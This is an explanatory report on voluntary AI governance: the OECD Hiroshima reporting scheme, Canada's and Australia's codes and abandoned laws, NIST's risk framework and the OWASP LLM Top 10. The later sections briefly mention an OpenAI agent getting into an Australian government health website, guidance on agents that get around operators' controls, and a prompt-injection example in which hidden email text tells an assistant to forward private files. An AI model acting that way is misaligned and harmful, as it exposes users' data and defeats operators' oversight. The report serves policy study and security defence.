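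Reporting may have helped the organisations themselves. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's site that shares its title with the Brookings review, draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 to report. Many said that getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities was as valuable as the published report. Defenders of voluntary codes hope for this kind of learning, but the evidence comes only from organisations that chose to take part. When researchers showed participants a draft system for scoring the reports, several objected strongly that rankings would discourage participation and reward showmanship. They may be right, but the scheme is meant to make companies comparable, and it is much less useful for that if nobody may rank them.

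### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting scheme on May 28, 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It replaced many open questions with structured ones, some with tick boxes and space for an explanation. Model developers, application makers and organisations that use AI now get different questions. It also covers large-scale risks and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

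Participants had asked for drop-down menus and questions suited to their role, but the main aim of the change was to attract smaller firms. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, in the French trade magazine Alliancy, reports that Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the change was meant to encourage businesses with fewer resources. The article calls the first year's total of 25 modest. There is a reasonable case for making the form easier, since small firms rarely have compliance staff who can write 30 pages and are often the ones deploying other companies' models.

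The new format has already produced figures that would have been hard to get from the old one. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published in December 2026, found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of those had specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight looked beyond the model to the tools, data and systems an agent can reach. The last figure shows a gap that other organisations could close.

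But a ticked box records only that a practice exists, and a two-person consultancy's tick counts as much as Microsoft's. The first round's long answers were often vague, so the loss of detail may be small. The change of questionnaire is probably a more serious problem because it makes the two rounds hard to compare. Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, which should have been the first chance to see whether they had changed.

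*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, identifies another gap in the reporting form. It describes version 2.0 as an improvement, but the form has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which precaution deals with which risk. A company could therefore complete it without naming any danger from its own systems.

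The push for more participants may also draw the scheme away from the developers of "the most advanced AI systems", for whom the G7 wrote the code. The 19 organisations that joined in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies, and only Cohere among them signed the Seoul commitments. The number of reports can therefore keep growing while the public learns little more about the companies that build frontier models.

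### Who pays and who decides

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page explains how the G7 gave the OECD the task but doesn't name a funder or give a budget. The OECD is funded mainly by its member governments, so they presumably cover most of the cost, perhaps with extra money from countries that care about the scheme. Japan is the most likely of these, since its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs a website on the process and it has hosted two meetings in Tokyo for the governments that support the process. Without a published budget, outsiders can't tell how easily one government could end the work by withdrawing its support.

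The OECD drafts the questionnaire, and the G7 governments set its direction. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, records that Italy's G7 presidency commissioned the scheme in 2024. In December 2025, under Canada's presidency, ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, and the OECD was testing a new version by March 2026. The G7 called the code a "living document", but version 2.0 is still based on the same eleven actions.

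The scheme's daily operation doesn't depend on the G7 presidency, because the OECD accepts reports all year, but recruitment seems to depend on which governments promote it. Nine of the first 25 participants were Japanese and none was French. In 2026, when France held the presidency and its government promoted the launch, ten of the 19 new participants were French. The United States is due to take over the presidency in 2027, and if it has other priorities, the scheme could continue with few new participants.

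### What the record is worth

Before 2025, no international body collected comparable statements from AI companies about how they manage risk. Now anyone can read what OpenAI, Google and a Korean school told the OECD, and can challenge them if their conduct differs. These reports are public, whereas European rules require developers to give regulators some technical documents that the public never sees. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the European regime also covers. A company that has already complied with the European rules can therefore report to the OECD with little extra work, so large developers that have not reported have less excuse.

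Participation is still very low. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the group of governments that support the process, but only 44 organisations have ever reported. Half of the respondents to the Brookings survey had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail, even though the reviewers had recruited them largely through professional networks, where awareness should be highest.

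Despite low numbers, a voluntary reporting scheme can still be useful if it helps prepare for a compulsory one. Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting today with climate reporting before 2017, when companies disclosed emissions in whatever form they liked. Reporting later moved to a common format, which governments then made part of binding rules. But the best evidence they cite for a change in conduct comes from mandatory reporting. After Britain required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers.

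CAIDP welcomed the first Hiroshima reports and in June 2025 urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. In their declaration that December, the ministers instead praised the "voluntary actions by AI providers" and noted interest in more such actions.

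## Canada's and Australia's codes and the laws that did not follow

In 2023, Canada's government launched a voluntary AI code as a stopgap until Parliament passed a binding law. Australia published a voluntary standard in 2024 while it consulted on making most of the same rules compulsory. Canada's bill died in January 2025 and Australia shelved its proposal in December 2025, leaving both countries with voluntary codes but without the binding rules they had proposed.

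### What Canada's signatories promised

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, launched the code on September 27, 2023, at an AI conference in Montreal. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had spent about six weeks consulting on it. *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes a public consultation with 92 respondents. *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa's voluntary code for generative AI* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes closed talks with companies, tech groups and academics.

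The code covers generative AI systems that can do many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT. ISED (2023) lists six outcomes that signatories commit to work towards:

- Accountability: organisations know their role, manage risks and share information with one another.
- Safety: they assess risks and deal with them before deployment.
- Fairness and equity: they assess how a system may affect different groups.
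- Transparency: they publish enough for consumers to choose sensibly and for experts to judge whether the risks are under control.
- Human oversight and monitoring: they watch how people use a system and update it when problems appear.
- Validity and robustness: the system works as intended and resists cyber attacks.

Eighteen specific measures fall under these headings, but no signatory takes on all of them. ISED separates developers, who build systems, from "managers", who run a system to provide a product or service. The developer of a widely available system takes on 16 measures, including an outside audit before release, a description of the training data and a free method for detecting the system's output. The developer of a system that is not widely available takes on 12. A manager takes on six measures for a public system and five for any other. A signatory bank that runs a chatbot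 for its own staff therefore promises to assess the risks, have a policy for managing them, share good practice, watch for harm and make clear that the chatbot is not a person.

The audit is a relatively strong promise, because few codes of the time included one. But a developer chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the result or send it to ISED. Developers of public systems must disclose some facts, but signatories have no other duty to report on how they keep the code, and ISED set no penalty for breaking it. In an open letter two days before the launch, forty-five organisations and academics compared the code to "a statement of principles" and complained that it left privacy out of its fairness assessment.

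### Who signed and who stayed out

The Government of Canada added signatories in batches from 2023 (*More organizations sign on to Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct*) to 2025 (*Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*).

| Announcement | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 14 | 14 |
| December 2023 | 8 | 22 |
| May 2024 | 8 | 30 |
| November 2024 | 10 | 40 |
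| March 2025 | 6 | 46 |

ISED's list still had 46 names in June 2026, so recruitment seems to have stopped after March 2025.

Many of the 46 signatories mainly use AI, study it or represent companies that do. They include the bank CIBC, the payment companies Mastercard and Interac, a charity for blind people, three research institutes, a lobby group for Canadian technology firms and the body that oversees Quebec's real estate brokers. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, comes closest to being a frontier developer. But even Cohere could argue that some of the strictest measures don't apply to it, because it sells to companies and governments rather than the general public.

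ISED's text opens with ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney as examples of the systems ISED was concerned about. Most of the companies for which Canada wrote its most demanding promises did not sign, including OpenAI, Midjourney, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The big American developers had made similar promises to the White House that July and may have seen no reason to repeat them in Ottawa. Only Cohere, IBM and Salesforce signed both the Canadian code and the White House commitments.

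A code for users of AI can still be worth having, because most Canadian organisations will never train a large model and a company can do harm by using someone else's model carelessly. But the code's two specific fairness measures, curating training data and testing for bias, apply only to developers. A company that buys a system to sort job applications commits to a general risk assessment but not to testing the system for bias.

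Shopify, the country's largest technology firm, refused openly. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that he would not support the code and called it "another case of EFRAID", an acronym the AI scientist Yann LeCun coined to mock people who think AI may threaten human existence. Lütke's complaint that the code came from exaggerated fear was not very accurate, because ISED's stated concerns were bias, impersonation, misuse and threats to health and safety, and most of the measures were ordinary testing and disclosure. It might be a fairer criticism of a code aimed at catastrophic risks, like the one companies agreed in Seoul the next year. Shopify risked little by declining, and Lütke evidently didn't expect customers to punish the company for it.

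### The Act that never left committee

Champagne had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. It would have placed binding duties on organisations that develop or run "high-impact" AI systems. ISED would have decided later, through regulations, which systems counted as high-impact and what those organisations had to do.

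The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading, a vote on its general principle, in April 2023. A committee began studying it on September 26, the day before Champagne launched the code. More than a year later, the bill was still in committee, according to the Government of Canada's *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct* (2024). In January 2025 the government prorogued Parliament, which ends a session and the unfinished bills in it. Nachez, in *AI for Everyone*, dates the end of the Act to the prorogation.

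Two months later, Champagne announced the last six signatories, a new advisory group on AI safety and a guide to putting the code into practice. His earlier announcements of new signatories had all described the bill alongside the code, but this one did not mention the bill.

ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* is for organisations that run AI systems, so it covers the part of the code with the fewest measures. It partly fills the gap on fairness by suggesting that buyers ask vendors for bias test results. It also suggests deciding in advance when to switch a system off and setting up teams to handle incidents. A firm with no AI specialists would probably find this useful. But ISED describes the guide as "not a checklist or a rigid set of steps", so nobody can use it to show that a signatory has fallen short.

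The government has publicised the number of signatories. To check whether the 46 keep their promises, someone would have to gather whatever each has chosen to publish, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Many of the 46 would have published very little, because managers promise to disclose almost nothing.

### What Ottawa did next

Mark Carney's government released ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on June 4, 2026. It mentions neither the code nor the failed Act. It promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate models, and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. Certification could provide the outside check that the code lacks, but the strategy doesn't specify who would do the testing or what a product would have to pass.

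The Canadian law firm Miller Thomson concludes that the government is not considering comprehensive AI legislation for now. The government has instead proposed narrower laws. According to Mondaq's *What Canada’s Ambitious AI Strategy Means For Business*, Bill C-34 would regulate AI chatbots and promote the watermarking of AI-generated content, and Bill C-36 would rewrite privacy law. A new Digital Safety Commission could impose fines of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. If the bills pass, signatories' promises to label AI-generated material may matter less than a statute on the same subject.

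Ottawa still uses voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 it published principles for building data centres, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, suggested that the federal government would not monitor whether companies followed them, because provinces and municipalities hold the relevant powers (Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*).

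In November, Canada also signed a non-binding international declaration on AI safety. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that voluntary standards have not worked. He pointed to the families in Tumbler Ridge, where a shooting has led to litigation over ChatGPT records. OpenAI never signed Canada's code, so the case can't show whether signatories follow it, but it illustrates the code's weakness: the maker of the most famous product in its scope has ignored it.

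### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's government published its standard on September 5, 2024, and consulted at the same time on a compulsory version for AI in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) has ten "guardrails":

1. Set up and publish a process for accountability.
2. Manage risks.
3. Protect AI systems and control the quality of their data.
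4. Test systems and monitor them in use.
5. Keep meaningful human control.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI.
7. Let people challenge decisions that affect them.
8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records so that third parties can assess compliance.
10. Engage with the people whom a system affects.

The first nine guardrails in the voluntary standard closely matched the proposed compulsory ones. The tenth called for consultation with stakeholders, where the compulsory list required conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules. An organisation that followed the voluntary standard would thus keep the records an assessor needed but would not have to undergo an assessment.

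The department wrote the standard mainly for organisations that deploy AI, because businesses had said during consultation that deployers most needed help. It left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version. To reach developers indirectly, it gave deployers advice on procurement, so that they could write the guardrails into contracts with their suppliers. This gives a voluntary standard some force, since a supplier that breaks a contract can face a claim for damages. It works best for large buyers, because a small business that subscribes to a chatbot has little chance of changing the terms.

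The department also told businesses that the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". This was probably one of the better reasons to adopt it, as long as businesses expected a law, because a company that complied early would have less to do when the law arrived.

On October 21, 2025, the government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six essential practices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls it "updated and simplified guidance" that "evolves" the standard, and has kept the ten guardrails on its website. Simplification may well have helped small firms, but it ended the close match between the voluntary list and the proposed law. A company that had worked through nine of the guardrails in 2024 had done most of the preparation for the compulsory regime, while one working through the six broader practices might not have.

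### The government shelves the compulsory version

The government released its National AI Plan on December 2, 2025, six weeks after the new guidance. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called the government's decision against compulsory guardrails "a major reversal". The government argued that existing laws were sufficient and that a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute could help with any gaps. Those laws include privacy, consumer protection, copyright, workplace and online safety law, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*.

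Economic arguments seem to have mattered a great deal. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended against compulsory guardrails in August 2025 because they might discourage innovation. The plan aimed to make Australia more attractive to AI investors. Ed Husic, the minister who had championed the guardrails, was no longer in the job. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, concluded that the government had given business what it wanted.

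### Australia changes its mind

The reversal lasted less than a year. On July 15, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory national standards for AI, which the government expected to put into law early in 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised rules mainly on the power and water that large data centres use and on training AI with Australian creative work, and left consumer safety to a later announcement. In August the voluntary standard and guidance were still the country's AI policy instruments in effect, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future*.

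Safety rules for frontier developers came on November 10, after an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Frontier companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
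- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes

Under the proposal, a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties" and have the audit and sanction powers that the 2024 standard lacked.

Australia's own standard was not much of a model for these duties, because it was written chiefly for deployers and none of its ten guardrails covers reporting incidents to the government. The duty to publish a safety framework is much closer to what companies promised in Seoul, but it would also apply to companies that did not sign there.

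Compulsory reporting could also discourage companies from being candid, which voluntary arrangements depend on, because a company may disclose less if the government can use what it learns to prosecute. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials may use information that a frontier company volunteers about unauthorised activity. The government's announcement did not include them, though it has accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

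### Did the codes displace the laws?

Canada and Australia fit the critics' claim that a code removes the pressure for a law. But a government nervous about regulating will probably both write a code and hesitate to legislate, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

Canada's dates offer some support for the critics. The bill was before Parliament for about 31 months, and Champagne launched the code almost exactly halfway through. The bill had reached committee by then, but it never came out. Champagne had less need to hurry the bill once he could point to the code's signatories.

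There are other explanations for the delay, however. Digital rights groups thought the bill dealt poorly with the harms of AI, while the Council of Canadian Innovators wanted more flexibility for companies. The bill also left its central definitions for later, which probably made agreement harder. It died when Parliament was prorogued, and BLG's *Canada’s new AI for All strategy* (2026) says that the change of government ended any prospect of its return. The 2026 strategy doesn't mention the code, though it would have been the natural place for Ottawa to say that the code had made a law unnecessary.

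The argument that voluntary codes displaced legislation is even weaker for Australia. The government justified dropping the guardrails by citing existing laws, and the advice it had received was about innovation. Its voluntary standard was still in place when it changed course in 2026, so the standard did not prevent a return to legislation once ministers wanted one. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the November announcement to growing unease over a string of hacking incidents. Those incidents appear to have influenced the government more than two years of voluntary guidance did.

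The critics may still be right on a narrower point, that a code makes it less embarrassing for a government to abandon a law. In March 2025 Champagne announced six new signatories and called the day's measures "a positive step forward", although the binding rules he had promised were dead. We can't tell from two countries how much difference this makes, because nobody knows what either government would have done without a code. A better test would compare governments that were equally reluctant to regulate, with and without codes.

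There is also little evidence for defenders' view that the codes are drafts of future laws. Canada's current bills deal with chatbots, online harm and privacy rather than the eighteen measures as a whole, and Australia's proposed duties would apply to a group of companies that its standard had largely left for later. Those duties are not yet law, and the November announcement did not include a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company. The government had published a proposal for ten compulsory guardrails in September 2024, but abandoned it within fifteen months.

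## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Canada and Australia published voluntary codes while planning binding laws, but in the United States a law came first. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidance on managing AI risks. NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. NIST does not inspect, certify or punish organisations that use the framework.

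### The four functions, applied to a hiring tool

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim for, grouped under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose, for example, that a retailer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

**Govern** covers the organisation as a whole. The retailer would work out which employment laws apply, keep a list of the AI systems it uses, train the staff involved and make its executives responsible for risk decisions. It would also plan what to do if the supplier's software fails, and how to safely stop using it.

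**Map** covers the setting in which the retailer will use the software. Before buying it, the retailer would write down what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. The software might reject good applicants, or reject some groups more often than others. The retailer would estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, decide how much risk it will accept, and say how recruiters will oversee the rankings. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

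Under **Measure**, the retailer would test the software in conditions like those in which it will be used, and document its accuracy, security, fairness and effect on privacy. People who did not build the software, or independent assessors, should take part. Applicants should have a way to report problems and appeal. If the retailer cannot measure a risk, it should record that too.

**Manage** covers what the retailer does with the results. The retailer would consider whether a method without AI would work as well, decide whether to use the software, and make someone responsible for switching it off if it doesn't work as intended. It would also tell people about errors that affect them.

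Suppose the test shows that the software shortlists 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, and NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules of this kind. But NIST sets no limit of its own, because the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A strict retailer would drop the software, while a lax one might write down the gap, decide it was acceptable and keep using the software. Both could say they had used the framework, although the second might still face a discrimination claim.

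NIST gives firmer advice about systems that are already causing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe. It advises organisations to stop building and using them until the danger is under control. It published this advice 16 months before companies made a similar promise in Seoul. However, no company had to promise to follow NIST's advice, and each organisation decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

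NIST deliberately left the framework loose, saying that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose only some of the categories. This is sensible for a document meant for organisations of every size and industry, since a firm with ten employees could not work through 72 outcomes. But it also means that nobody can say exactly when an organisation has failed to follow the framework.

### Profiles and the risks of generative AI

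A profile adapts the framework to one setting or technology, and NIST gives hiring as an example. The retailer could write a "current profile" of how it manages risk now and a "target profile" of how it wants to manage it. If it tests only for accuracy today and wants to add fairness tests and an appeals process, the differences between the two profiles show what it has left to do. NIST does not provide a template, so two retailers' profiles may be hard to compare.

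On July 26, 2024, under an executive order by President Biden, NIST published a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes 12 risks, including help with making weapons, leaks of personal data and abusive sexual imagery. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile.

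Two of the 12 risks matter a great deal for hiring. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content. A language model that summarises CVs might credit an applicant with a degree she does not have. The other is homogenisation. If many employers rely on the same model, they may all wrongly reject the same applicant.

The profile is less useful for frontier models. NIST limited it to risks with evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, the profile cited research finding that language models offered minimal help beyond ordinary search engines. Ten months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that risk for Claude Opus 4. Relying on evidence made the profile more credible in 2024 but also meant it would need frequent updates. NIST promised to add risks in future revisions, but in June 2026 its framework page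 still listed the July 2024 edition.

The next profile will cover critical infrastructure. NIST released a concept note for it on April 7, 2026, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

### Staff, consultation and money

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads work on the framework. For version 1.0, it issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. For the generative AI profile, it ran an open working group online and credited eight staff members and guest researchers by name. This process was more open than that of any of the company frameworks, and it let critics and small organisations comment before publication.

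Congress funds NIST. The 2020 act authorised $64 million for the agency's AI work in the 2021 fiscal year, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but Congress sets the actual amounts in annual spending laws. The money also covers much more than the framework. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST described work on testing models, detecting deepfakes and securing data centres, but gave no separate cost for the framework (NIST, 2026).

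The presentation suggests that NIST had plenty of other work to do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the agency in more than 25 recommended actions, and NIST asked its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. A publicly funded code is more likely to last than one that depends on volunteers or a company's goodwill, but the framework still competes with newer assignments for the same experts.

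A consortium of outside organisations also helps NIST. In 2023 the Biden administration told the agency to set it up, and it launched in early 2024 with about 200 partners, later growing to more than 280. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits, and state and local governments. Members must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models.

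The consortium probably had little influence on the framework's original text, which NIST published a year before the group began work. Its later influence is hard to trace. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The public can therefore see who belongs to the consortium but not what members asked for or whether NIST listened. This matters because some members build the systems that NIST's guidance covers.

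### The 2025 instruction and the unfinished revision

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. After President Trump repealed the order, his administration began to change NIST's work on AI.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
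| July 23, 2025 | The AI Action Plan tells NIST to remove certain subjects from the framework |
| March 27, 2026 | NIST lists a revised framework among its future work |
| May 29, 2026 | The AI Safety Institute Consortium becomes the NIST AI Consortium |
| August 2026 | NIST's website describes the revised framework as "in progress" |
| Late September 2026 | Trump tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |
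| October 2026 | The testing body and the consortium are using new names that refer to super intelligence |

A notice in NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, explains that the July 2025 instruction was to eliminate references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework has a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. It also calls for organisations to assess the environmental impact of training models, a subject close to climate change.

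For the retailer, the important question is whether NIST will keep the guidance on bias. Testing whether a system treats groups unfairly is a separate outcome from having a diverse team, and the instruction did not mention such testing. NIST could remove the diversity category and keep the bias tests. If it read the instruction more broadly and removed the tests too, applicants would lose the part of the framework that protects them most directly.

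NIST has already removed other material from its website. An archived copy of its framework page from January 2025, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), mentions Biden's order and a State Department profile on AI and human rights. Neither was on the page by June 2026.

The renamings are a poor guide to what has changed in practice. In May, NIST announced that the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption while continuing some of its earlier work. One of its six new task groups covers chemical and biological security. Another will look for ways to deal with misinformation when intelligence analysts use language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The administration wants the word "misinformation" removed from the framework but is still letting NIST study the problem.

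NIST has also continued to write voluntary guidance on serious risks. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices include stopping the behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. They are more specific than most of the 2023 framework, and developers of frontier models can use them directly.

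The framework has changed more slowly. Thirteen months after the instruction, NIST still had not finished a revision that nominally consisted of deleting three subjects. The new version number will show how much has changed, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and would call a minor one 1.1. NIST had not released a "version 2.0" by August 2026, though some websites may already refer to one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency retitled and updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

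This history shows the weakness of a government-owned code. An administration can order changes to NIST's framework for political reasons, just as a company can rewrite its own safety framework for commercial ones. NIST at least announced what it had been told to remove, so users know which parts to watch.

### Reach and effect

NIST has no register of users, so nobody knows how many organisations follow the framework. Its website collects examples of use, but these cannot show how common use is. Survey results would also be hard to interpret, because an organisation that has achieved two of the 72 outcomes and one that has achieved all of them could both truthfully say they use the framework.

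The best evidence that companies value the framework comes from their lobbying. On February 13, 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions" during the revision. They called it "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development" (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026). They said it gave everyone a common language and that some companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice.

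The associations' letter supports the claim that some large firms use the framework, though it does not show how many do or how thoroughly. Businesses have a reason to praise a voluntary framework, since the alternative might be a compulsory one. But the associations could have stayed silent or asked NIST to scrap the document, and their members would have had no reason to defend guidance they never used.

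The framework's effect on safety is unknown. In 2023, NIST promised to work with others on ways to measure whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and to share the results. NIST's March 2026 presentation describes many evaluations of AI models but none of the framework. No published study appears to compare organisations that use the framework with similar ones that do not, as economists did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

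Such a study would be difficult but possible. A group of employers could record their hiring software's error rates and the gaps between groups of applicants, adopt the framework at different times, and compare the results. The current and target profiles would not be enough, because they record changes in an organisation's procedures, and the chemical industry's experience shows that better procedures do not always reduce harm.

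### State laws that treat adherence as a defence

Some state legislators have given the framework legal weight while keeping it voluntary. Companies that follow it can use that as a defence if they are accused of breaking a separate law.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company may be fined up to $200,000 for a violation it cannot cure. A company can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

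This gives the company two reasons to do the work. Following the profile reduces what it might have to pay, and the company can look for its own violations more safely because finding one no longer leads automatically to a penalty. The documentation outcomes also become more valuable, since the company will need records to prove its case. The Texas defence may matter little to the retailer, though, because hiring software usually discriminates by accident and the act covers only intentional discrimination.

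Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions, including hiring. As passed, it gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework or a comparable one. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise it, so employers cannot assume that the defence still applies in its original form.

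To apply either state's provision, a court would have to decide how many of the framework's 72 outcomes amount to compliance, because NIST does not certify users and expressly lets them choose among the categories. A company that picked the easy outcomes could at least argue that NIST had allowed it. Legislators could avoid this problem by naming the outcomes a company must achieve to use the defence.

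Referring to the "latest version" also lets a federal agency change the meaning of a state law. This spares legislators from updating the statute whenever the technology changes. But Colorado's act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and NIST is now revising its framework under instructions to remove references to diversity and equity. If the revision also weakened the guidance on bias, a company could qualify for such a defence while doing less to prevent discrimination.

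## Technical codes written by volunteer experts

NIST pays the people who write its framework, but many other technical codes for AI are written by experts whom the code's owner does not pay. Some do this work on their employers' time and others in the evenings.

Relying on volunteers slows drafting, because experts have to fit it around other work and need many meetings to reach a consensus. It also affects a code's scope, since people tend to volunteer for subjects that they already know or that their employers need. The balance of interests in the code depends on who can spare staff. A company that can spare four engineers for two years will usually have more influence than a charity that can spare one person for one day a week.

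### The OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community of software security specialists, best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. In August 2023 its volunteers published a similar list for applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Prompt injection has topped every edition of the OWASP project's list. An attacker might, for example, hide text in an email that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's private files. In the 2026 edition, leaks of sensitive information come second and "excessive agency" third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which the magazine produced in partnership with the project. Excessive agency means that developers have given a system more access or freedom than it needs.

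Strategize Your Career's *Your AI assistant is a security risk*, a post for software engineers, says that more than 600 people from at least 18 countries built OWASP's list of LLM risks. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) says that OWASP's wider project on generative AI has more than 30,000 members, though most of them probably do no drafting. It also names F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo among the project's corporate supporters. These firms sell security products or services, so they gain when customers worry about the risks on the list, but that doesn't mean they shaped the ranking.

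Until 2026 the OWASP LLM Top 10 ranking depended on practitioners' opinions. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the new edition gives votes 75 percent of the weight and data from 6,639 real incidents 25 percent. The project leads kept most of the weight on votes because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment.

A simplified example shows how much difference the data can make. Suppose that OWASP just averaged positions, and that voters ranked a risk ninth while the incident data ranked it second. Its score would be

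0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25,

which would put it around seventh place. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or other systems rely on, moved in much this way. Voters put it near the bottom and the incident data near the top, and it rose two places to seventh. So the data can correct the volunteers' judgment but will rarely overrule it.

Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking although the databases contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect": companies work so hard to block the attack that few attempts succeed. This is plausible, but companies may also fail to notice such attacks or choose not to report them. The explanation should also be used sparingly, because volunteers could use the same reasoning to explain away almost any inconvenient gap in the data.

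The second edition of the OWASP list, labeled 2025, came out in November 2024 and the third in August 2026, a gap of 21 months in a field that changes every few weeks. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese developers' forum, notes that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest more than a week after the new one appeared elsewhere on the site. Small lapses like this are common when the people who maintain a document have other jobs.

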